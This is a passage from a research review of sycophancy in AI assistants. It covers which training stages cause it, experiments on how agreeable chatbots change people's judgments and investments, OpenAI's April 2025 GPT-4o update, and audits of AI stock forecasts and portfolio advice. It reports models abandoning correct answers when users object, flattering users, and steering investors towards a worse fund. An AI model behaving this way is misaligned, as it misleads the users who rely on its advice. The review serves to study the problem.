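| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validating and sparing the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in another four, and left one unchanged. Across all nine, the score rose by only 0.3 points on average.

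The 92% figure makes the effect of preference training look somewhat smaller than it was. On the opinion test, the neutral score is about 50%, and preference training moved Tülu 3 from 35 points above that to 42, an increase of a fifth. It also raised OLMo 3's score on all three tests. But its effect was not consistent across models, and it should have been if training on human approval reliably taught them to agree with users.

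Supervised fine-tuning had larger effects, though not always in the same direction. It raised scores on the advice test by 27 to 35 points, but the models abandoned correct answers less often than their base versions had. One of the largest later changes came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning. The study doesn't explain the rise. In that stage, the developers rewarded some answers that a program could verify, but an AI judge scored answers to general chat requests and may have favoured agreement.

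These models are small, and base models often wrote malformed answers, which makes their scores less reliable. The tests measure agreement and validation, not forecasts. A model could agree with every user and still have an average signed error of zero if its optimistic and pessimistic users were equally common and equally wrong.

### Conflicting results for the same stage

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, another study of OLMo 3 7B, reached a different conclusion about preference training. The model abandoned correct multiple-choice answers 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. In Yang and colleagues' version of the test, preference training raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%, but their simulated user argued harder, and the model was already giving in most of the time before preference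 training.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a more general explanation of why such studies disagree. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how far the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer in the first place. They measure firmness as

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

and they call the amount by which a suggestion reduces the gap its push. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

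Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 15%. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the gap, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio, is about 1.4. If a user suggests the wrong answer and this reduces the gap by 1.6, the model switches to it. Now suppose post-training makes the model more confident, raising the ratio to 20 to 1 and the gap to 3.0. The same reduction of 1.6 leaves the right answer ahead by about 4 to 1, and the model keeps it. A test that counts changed answers would show less sycophancy after post-training, even though the user's suggestion affected the model just as much.

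This matters for forecasts because a user who asks for a probability sees the shift directly. For a yes-or-no event, moving from odds of 20 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1 lowers the forecast from 95% to 80%. The most likely outcome stays the same, so a multiple-choice test would show no change.

Yao and colleagues applied this method to 13 model versions from five lines of development and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first is deference to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model showed it, and each gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is abandoning an answer after the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without offering a reason or another answer. Every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model, even at the same level of firmness.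 Some of those versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, so the habit can begin before that stage.

Yang and colleagues' base models, by contrast, often gave in. This may be because their simulated user could supply arguments and a rival answer, and base models already defer to claims of that kind. An assistant asked about a fund might defer to a user who says at the start that the fund is a winner, or give in to one who protests at a forecast of 13%.

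Even where preference training clearly increases sycophancy, human approval may not be the cause. For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected, without anyone judging the answers. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs in the full dataset involved a user correcting a fact, so the trained model seems to have picked up the large model's habit from many small differences between the two models' answers. Tülu 3's tendency to give in fell slightly during preference training, for which its developers had an AI judge choose among answers from many models.

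Preference training can also make a model better at deciding when to defer to a source. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained a small Qwen model on pairs in which the chosen answer changed only if a source's stated reliability exceeded the model's certainty. The share of correct decisions rose from 64% to 84%. It was 50% after supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers. Whether preference training increases sycophancy therefore depends heavily on what the labels reward.

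### Warmer answers without preference training

Supervised fine-tuning meant to change only a model's manner can also make the model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages and replies from real conversations with AI assistants and rewrote each reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs.

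The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The difference was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

To check that warmth was responsible, and not just the extra training, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Depending on the test, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on one test. The warm models mostly still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

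A developer who wants a friendly assistant could therefore make it more sycophantic without collecting any ratings. But all five models had already been through post-training, so the warm examples may have brought out a tendency that preference training had created. Training a base model in the same way would help rule that out.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask their models for forecasts. Warmth and hope may be connected in the text models learn from, much as the cancer patients described earlier found the more optimistic doctor more compassionate. If so, warm models should also rate users' plans as more likely to succeed. A researcher could test this by asking the warm, cold and original models the same forecasting questions and comparing their answers with what happened.

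### Which stage is responsible

None of these studies measured hopeful forecasts immediately before and after preference training, so the prediction that models start to favour them at that stage remains untested. The closest evidence mostly contradicts it. Mistral's chat model became more bullish, apparently without any preference training, and the Qwen model already overrated research proposals before post-training began.

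Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Examples for supervised fine-tuning and for preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised fine-tuning examples. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were for supervised fine-tuning. Datasets built around personas tended to score higher, and the highest-scoring ones often described named individuals and contained words such as "pleased" and "glad".

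The amount of data is an imperfect guide to its influence, however, because preference training depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. A small set of pairs that all differ in the same direction can have a large effect, as OLMo 3's did.

More seriously, the training stages aren't independent. Older preference-trained models wrote a sizeable part of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. If raters' tastes made those models cheerful, a new model could copy that before its own preference training started. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the companies that trained the older models don't publish their methods. As a first check, they scored a public collection of human preferences, which activated the sycophancy direction less than either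 kind of training data did.

A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on answers written by people and the other on a preference-trained assistant's answers to the same questions. If only the second copy gave more hopeful forecasts, it would have picked up the effect of human approval by imitating the assistant. Changing the second copy's own preference training, which comes later, could not then prevent the problem, though it might still correct it.

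## Experiments with people who receive AI advice

If users like sycophantic assistants, developers have a reason to keep them that way, whichever stage of training caused the sycophancy. It should also worry users if it changes what they believe or do. Two large experiments published in 2026 tested both possibilities, and their results seem to conflict. Two other experiments looked at how chatbots affect people's investments.

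### Personal disputes

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

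The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

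The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on seven-point scales, with the sycophantic version than with the critical one.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
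| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the sycophantic version, and it changed how they saw the dispute. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

The preference was modest. If quality ratings in the live chats follow a bell curve, someone who used the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than someone who used the critical one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference in the earlier worked example, where training with a small β greatly amplified the preference.

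The preference for sycophantic advice was weakest when people discussed their own disputes. This is some evidence against Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer. But other differences between a live chat and a short written reply may explain the result.

Changing how the advice was presented did little to reduce its influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-sounding replies with neutral ones, and sycophancy affected people's judgments about equally with either tone. In another, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more, but sycophancy affected them no more than it affected people who thought an AI had written it.

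Participants also rated the sycophantic and critical versions as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, clients discount an adviser's statements when they suspect slant. People who don't notice the slant have no reason to discount the advice.

These experiments did not include neutral replies for comparison. Cheng and colleagues considered including them, but found that people often took them as approval. The results therefore can't separate how much sycophantic advice made people surer of themselves from how much criticism made them less sure.

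### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who made their decisions without a chatbot. Each of their 1,510 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill or investing. In 24 of the tasks, the decision could affect real payments.

Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, while others had an extra instruction to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning.

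Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of its arguments were on the user's side. With the extra instruction, those figures rose to 58.7 points and 77%.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the final choices of people who started out leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After talking to it, people leaning towards a high number chose 0.11 standard deviations lower, and people leaning towards a low number chose 0.10 higher. Sycophancy should widen the gap if it pushes people further in the direction they already favour, and 82% of 249 researchers surveyed predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen it.

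This is probably because the ordinary chatbot still mentioned some arguments against the user's leaning, which were the ones the user was most likely to have overlooked. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people who used this chatbot made smaller errors than people without a chatbot.

The table compares both chatbots with no chatbot, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
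|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their beliefs about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about their choice in other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the moderating effect on choices, but it didn't push choices further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. It did make people more certain that their earlier leanings were right. It is harder to tell whether they became overconfident, because most of the tasks depended on personal preferences and had no correct answer.

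Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. If the usefulness ratings follow a bell curve, the ordinary chatbot would receive the higher rating only about 52% of the time.

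The underlying model affected participants' approval more than sycophancy did. Participants rated chatbots based on GPT-5.2 as more useful than those based on the older GPT-4o, by 0.18 points, and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want them again. A developer could therefore win more approval by making an assistant more capable than by making it more sycophantic.

### Portfolios and stock forecasts

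Two of the tasks resemble questions that investors ask. In one, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account paying 2% and an exchange-traded fund of shares that had historically returned about 5% a year. In the other, they forecast what $100 in the S&P 500 would be worth after three years.

Conlon and Schwardmann plot the results for these tasks separately, but give exact figures only for the five financial tasks combined. The others involved estimating taxes, saving money for a week and deciding how much extra to pay for a hybrid car. Across the five, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the groups by 0.15 standard deviations and the more sycophantic one by 0.12. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so the true effects could be close to zero. The ordinary chatbot came close to significantly widening the gap in only one task, deciding what to pay for coffee.

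Across the five tasks, people leaning towards a high number ended up 0.17 standard deviations lower after using the ordinary chatbot and 0.19 lower after using the more sycophantic one. Neither chatbot clearly changed the choices of people leaning towards a low number. In the portfolio and stock-forecasting tasks, a high number meant putting more money into shares or expecting a larger gain. If those two tasks followed the general pattern, the chatbots made hopeful investors more cautious and had no clear effect on cautious ones. But a high number meant something different in the other three tasks, such as a larger tax bill, so the combined result is only weak evidence for this.

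A conversation from the portfolio task shows how sycophancy can make people more cautious. A participant who was leaning towards the savings account told the ordinary chatbot that a 15% fall in the fund would bother them. The chatbot suggested putting about 80% in savings and later called choosing peace of mind "a smart move". The participant put only $200 into the fund. The advice may have suited someone who disliked risk, but it didn't encourage optimism about the fund.

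The stock-forecasting task doesn't show whether the chatbots made people too optimistic. The experiment took place in March 2026, so the investment's value after three years won't be known until 2029. Even then, a single outcome would reveal little about whether the forecasts were biased.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement about what people prefer comes from differences in what the studies compared. Cheng and colleagues compared criticism with advice about as sycophantic as that of commercial assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot of roughly ordinary sycophancy with a more sycophantic one. Of the 54 other models they tested, about 65% were less sycophantic than the first chatbot and all were less sycophantic than the second.

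Both results would make sense if people like a moderate amount of agreement. They would then prefer an ordinary assistant to a critical one, but wouldn't want it to agree with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already be close to the level users like best. If so, training on approval could make a critical model more sycophantic but would stop rewarding sycophancy beyond that level. This depends on the reward model or AI judge matching people's preferences, and some of the general-purpose models tested as judges favoured flattery more than people did.

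The subject of the advice may also matter. People discussing a dispute have a reason to want to hear that they behaved well. In the imagined disputes, Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so advice endorsing the person's behaviour was likely to mislead. In most of the economic tasks, participants had little pride at stake and advice in either direction could be reasonable. Forecasting whether an index fund will rise seems closer to the economic tasks, while forecasting whether the user's own restaurant will succeed may be closer to a dispute, because a low estimate can sound like criticism.

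Cheng and colleagues mainly asked people how they felt and what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly recorded decisions. Their results on beliefs were more similar, because the more sycophantic chatbot in the economic tasks also made people surer of their original view.

The experiments also suggest a similar cause, which is that the replies favoured the user's side. Sycophantic replies about disputes were less likely to discuss the other person's point of view. In the economic tasks, the share of arguments supporting the user predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. An assistant could therefore make an investor more hopeful by leaving out reasons why a fund might fail, even if its tone were neutral. Removing only the compliments might not prevent this.

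Adding a group with no chatbot to the experiment on real disputes would help to settle the disagreement about the effects of sycophancy. If people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right than people who talked to nobody, the difference in subject would probably explain much of that disagreement.

### Chatbots and the decision to invest

In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot affects people's willingness to invest in shares at all. The 374 participants made investment decisions with a search engine, a chatbot or no extra information. Those with a chatbot were significantly more likely than either other group to enter the stock market and to stay invested. They also seemed to find investing easier and to feel more confident in their choices.

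This could benefit people who would otherwise keep long-term savings in cash. It also doesn't require a hopeful forecast, because a chatbot can make investing easier to understand without exaggerating the likely return. The result fits Gennaioli and colleagues' theory that nervous investors pay advisers for reassurance. An AI assistant might provide some of that reassurance more cheaply while recommending an index fund.

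In the same experiment, Damm and colleagues gave participants particular beliefs and found that a chatbot helped people confirm and strengthen those beliefs. This risk didn't depend on the chatbot being biased, because people could ask it to support what they wanted to believe.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, investors benefit from pleasant beliefs but have no adviser to help sustain them. With an AI assistant, someone who hopes a fund will do well can ask for five reasons why it might and get five accurate ones. If they asked for the chance that it will beat its index, the answer might be much less encouraging. Training an assistant to give calibrated probabilities would not help a user who never asks for one.

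The way people ask for advice may also explain why the chatbots in the economic tasks had a moderating effect. The suggested opening message in those tasks described the decision and the user's leaning but didn't ask for arguments on one side, so the chatbot could mention the other side and often did.

### Steering people between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how strongly a chatbot instructed to promote a particular fund could influence which fund people chose. In each of six periods, every investor received 100 units of experimental money, decided how much to put into an index fund, and then chose between two providers.

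Both funds tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. One charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units for each purchase and 3% of the final value. If someone invests x units in each period, the amount they receive at the end is proportional to

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

With x = 50, the first fund is better, giving 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 against 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 for the second. With x = 100, the second is better, giving 91.2 against 89.2. The two are equal at about 67 units. Since the index affects both funds equally, the better choice is the same whether the market rises or falls.

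The researchers told the chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote a randomly chosen fund, but they didn't suggest any arguments. When they asked the model only to identify the better fund in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time, so it was generally able to give correct advice.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after receiving advice.

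| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated affiliation | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person paid to promote a fund | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser paid to promote a fund | 82% | 38% |

Compared with no advice, the unaffiliated chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and reduced it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot influenced investors more than advice from ordinary people did. The difference between the chatbot and professional advisers was smaller, and it was less certain because only 200 investors received professional advice.

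Disclosing a conflict of interest made no clear difference. Greubel and colleagues told investors using the bank's chatbot that another participant, acting as the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice, but not which choice would earn the bonus or how large it was. A more specific warning might have worked better. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which a chatbot persuaded people to choose sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

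Good judgement only partly protected investors from bad advice. Those who invested at least 67 units tended to be more financially literate. Without advice, 88% of them chose the better fund, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

However, participants had little reason to check the advice carefully, because someone who put all 100 units into the fund in every period would lose only about 6 pence on average by choosing the wrong provider. People might do more research before investing their retirement savings, though the difference between real funds' fees can also look small in any one year.

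It isn't clear why the chatbot was so persuasive. It mentioned fees in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for human advisers, but differences in the types of argument didn't explain its advantage. Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 and the human advisers' 4.7. These ratings statistically explained a considerable part of the chatbot's advantage, but the chatbot also ran on GPT-5 mini, which may have rated its own style more highly.

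The experiment shows that many people will follow bad financial advice from an AI, so if training gave an assistant a preference for funds with exciting stories and high fees, some users would probably follow its advice. The experiment isn't evidence that training on approval teaches assistants to give such advice, because the chatbot was instructed to promote the worse fund. The chatbot also didn't need to give a hopeful forecast, since the market affected both funds equally.

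### Ratings of hopeful and confident forecasts

These four experiments don't directly test whether people reward an AI for hopeful forecasts. None of them varied only how optimistic or certain an AI forecast was, or compared people's ratings before and after they learned the outcome. The experiments on human advisers described earlier come closer, particularly those on certainty. Their results may apply to AI, because telling people that a reply came from a human didn't change how strongly sycophancy affected them. But that finding concerned disputes, and people may expect more precise probabilities from a computer than from a person.

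A direct test could use events with about a 50% chance of happening and show people otherwise identical AI replies that put the chance at 70% or 30%. The researcher would promise a small payment to a random half of the participants if the event happened and to the other half if it didn't, so each forecast would be good news for one half. Participants would rate the forecasts immediately and again after the outcome. If people like hopeful forecasts, those who gain if the event happens should give the 70% forecast higher first ratings, and those who gain if it doesn't should give the 30% forecast higher ones.

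The 50% chance matters for the second set of ratings, given after people learn the outcome, because forecasts of 70% and 30% are each closer to the outcome half the time. With the equally wrong forecasts suggested earlier, 60% and 20% for an event with a 40% chance, the lower one would be closer whenever the event didn't happen, which is 60% of the time. People who judged by closeness would then seem to prefer gloomy forecasts.

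About 800 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 55% preference for the hopeful forecast, which is large enough to matter in training.

The researcher could study certainty by comparing forecasts of 60% and 90% for events that happen 60% of the time. Participants would need to see a long series of outcomes before rating the forecasts again, because a single outcome will usually make the bolder forecast look better.

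## What released assistants forecast, recommend and change in practice

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of user approval making a released assistant worse is the GPT-4o update mentioned in the first section. OpenAI started rolling it out on 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

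A Reddit user wrote that the new ChatGPT had called their plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and encouraged them to invest $30,000 in it. That advice implies that the business could succeed, which no sensible forecast would support. But the user was probably joking and the model's reply may have continued the joke, so the exchange is better evidence of flattery than of a mistaken forecast.

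OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Some reflect whether answers are correct, safe or in line with the company's rules, and others reflect whether users like them. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

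A small change in weights can have this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.7 higher. If the ratings count for 20% of the total reward, the frank reply is ahead by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.10. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.10. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that flatters in 20% of its replies, training would reduce flattery to about 8% in the first case and raise it to about 40% in the second.

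The update also changed the model's memory of users and its access to fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. Such a test is poor at catching a model that has learned to win approval, because it mostly measures approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

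Users liked the update, which seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people liked extra sycophancy slightly less. But the update changed several things at once, so users may have liked it for reasons other than sycophancy.

OpenAI first tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. It then restored the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings were good. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice users can judge within weeks, but it would do little for a ten-year forecast about a fund. According to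 *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a commercial assistant more sycophantic. A single incident can't show how often this happens, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover whether the model's forecasts became more hopeful. Users noticed the flattery within days because it was so obvious, but they would be much less likely to notice a forecast that was ten percentage points too high.

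### Forecasts of share prices

Share prices are convenient for testing forecasts because the outcomes are public. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They repeated this for about 10,000 combinations of share and month between 1926 and 2023, leaving out names and dates so that the model couldn't recall what had happened.

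The model forecast an average gain of 2.2% for the month. The shares had gained an average of 1.4% a month in the data it saw, and they went on to gain 1.1%. On average, the forecasts were therefore about 1.1 percentage points too high. Compounded over a year, the forecast gain would be about 30% and the actual gain about 14%.

Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. This is partly reasonable, because investors expect to earn something for taking risk even though shares often fall. But the shortage of negative forecasts doesn't explain all of the optimism, since the model's higher forecasts were also too high.

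GPT-4o was only slightly overconfident. Chen and colleagues asked it for a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Returns fell between the two 76.9% of the time, close to the intended 80%. When company executives gave similar ranges for the whole stock market, the market's return fell inside them only 36% of the time. Returns exceeded GPT-4o's high figure 12.7% of the time instead of the intended 10%, so it didn't exaggerate the chance of a very large gain, the prospect that would most please Brunnermeier and Parker's investors.

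GPT-4o looked much more overconfident when Chen and colleagues asked it a different kind of question. They gave it 12 weeks of returns for ten shares and asked it to rank the shares by their return in the following week. It gave the latest week's return more than ten times as much weight as the previous week's, while people who had ranked the same shares in an online contest gave it about three times as much. Weekly returns tend to reverse, so the shares that GPT-4o ranked highly tended to do worse than the others, yet its average stated confidence in the rankings was 73%.

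*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar error. When asked for monthly forecasts, a model predicted that recent share returns would continue. If a share had returned 10 percentage points more in the latest month, the model's forecast for the next month was about 4 points higher.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested three models released between June and August 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3. The models could look up prices, indicators and news from before a given date, and they forecast an S&P 500 stock's return over the next one to 126 trading days. On 396 tasks, they predicted a gain 69% to 70% of the time, but only 51% of the returns were positive.

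Other figures in the study make it possible to work out where the errors were. Claude Fable 5 was wrong about the direction on 20.6% of tasks, and it predicted gains on 18.2 percentage points more tasks than had them. Let x be the share of tasks on which it predicted a gain and the price fell, and y the share on which it predicted a fall and the price rose. Then

x + y = 20.6 and x − y = 18.2

so x is 19.4 and y is 1.2. The model mistook about 40% of falls for gains but only about 2% of gains for falls. The figures for GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 imply nearly the same pattern.

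These models probably lean towards good news. Guo and colleagues chose tasks on which the evidence available at the time supported what later happened, so a forecaster who read that evidence well would have predicted many more falls than the models did. Without such evidence, predicting gains more often than they occur can be reasonable. If every share had a 52% chance of rising and a forecaster knew nothing else, the best guess would be a gain every time.

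The size of the forecasts complicates this conclusion. The typical forecast was only about 40% as large as the actual move, so although the models predicted gains too often, those gains were often small where Chen and colleagues' older model predicted large ones. Comparing the average forecast with the average return would be the better measure of optimism, and the forecast might not be far above the return. The models may also have learned some of the outcomes during training, because Guo and colleagues' tasks began in May 2025. The models' scores were lowest on the most recent tasks, where a simple rule that follows recent price trends beat all three.

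The MIT finance professor Andrew Lo argues in Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025) that institutions know how to handle biased prompts, while ordinary investors are less familiar with AI's tendency towards optimism.

These audits support the prediction that assistants' forecasts err upward, at least for shares. They don't show that training on approval is the cause. In Chen and colleagues' test, the model's input was only numbers, with no user to please, and its optimism could come from the base model. The market forecasts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.78), which could reflect similar training text or raters with similar tastes.

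### Index funds and stock picks

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds. An assistant that appealed to savers the way active funds do would instead steer them towards star managers and promising shares.

They asked about 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send to an AI for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the lives of 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year, the simulated person sent a message written by someone of similar age, income and employment, with the figures changed to fit. The person followed the AI's advice, and the simulation then drew that year's pay and investment returns.

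When the simulated people followed the advice, more than 99% of them invested in shares, putting in an average of around 65% of their savings. Most of this went into diversified funds, while individual shares, gold and cryptocurrency each received only a few per cent. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice. Stanford's business school reports that the models often named Vanguard or Fidelity index funds when users hadn't asked for a particular product.

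The answers also covered subjects that users rarely mentioned. About 83% of answers discussed keeping money within easy reach, usually as an emergency fund, compared with 6% of users' messages. High-yield savings accounts came up in 59% of answers and fewer than 4% of messages. Choukhmane and colleagues mention the worry that assistants would tell people what they want to hear to keep them engaged. These results are evidence against that, because telling people to build up cash first isn't an obvious way to please someone who wants to start investing.

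The advice had other faults. It relied on simple rules and made people cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings. The model also recommended putting less into shares when women had written the messages. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical messages and found that the label accounted for about a third of the difference. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote.

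However, these users sent a single request and did not argue with the answer. The survey told them to ask how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options, which an assistant can easily answer by recommending an index fund. A harder test would be a user who is already keen on a particular share and objects when the assistant advises against it.

Older models gave worse investment advice. For *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in 2023 how to invest $10,000, varying the user's age and willingness to take risks. More than 51% of the money went into active funds or individual shares. The portfolios cost more than a global index fund, and US companies made up over 93% of their shares, compared with 59% of the index fund's. The researchers later found similar faults in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

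The models recommended more active investments to users who wanted more risk. In some cases, the share of the portfolio in recently popular stocks rose from under 1% for cautious users to 38% for adventurous ones. Under standard investment theory, an adventurous user would instead hold more of the same diversified fund, so the models seem to have followed users' tastes in a way that didn't serve them well. The answers were fairly assertive, but about 95% came with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a financial adviser. A disclaimer may protect the company that provides the assistant without making the recommendation any less hopeful.

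When told "I don't want to pay any management fees", ChatGPT still allocated more than 48% of the money to active funds or individual shares. Asking it to avoid common mistakes, including poor diversification and active management, worked better, reducing the active share by more than 32%. The model could therefore give better advice than it normally did, but only to users who knew what to ask for, and those users have less need of the advice.

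The newer models may have improved, but the studies also asked different questions. Winder and colleagues requested a table of investments with ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares and funds on an exchange, which may have encouraged the models to list individual companies. Sending the same request to GPT-5.2 would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 types of investor. The models generally gave suitable advice that reflected the investor's circumstances, though some favoured investments in the investor's home country. The portfolios' past performance was about as good as that of professionally managed benchmarks. Past performance is a weak test, because the models may have learned from their training text which investments had already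 done well.

*AI Managed Household Portfolios*, by Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, collected daily stock recommendations from several models and tracked their later performance. Altiorem's summary of the study lists ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models and says that some prompts asked for shares that would beat a market index over one year. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose share prices had recently risen. Media attention was the main influence on their choices. The portfolios earned no significant return beyond what their risks would explain.

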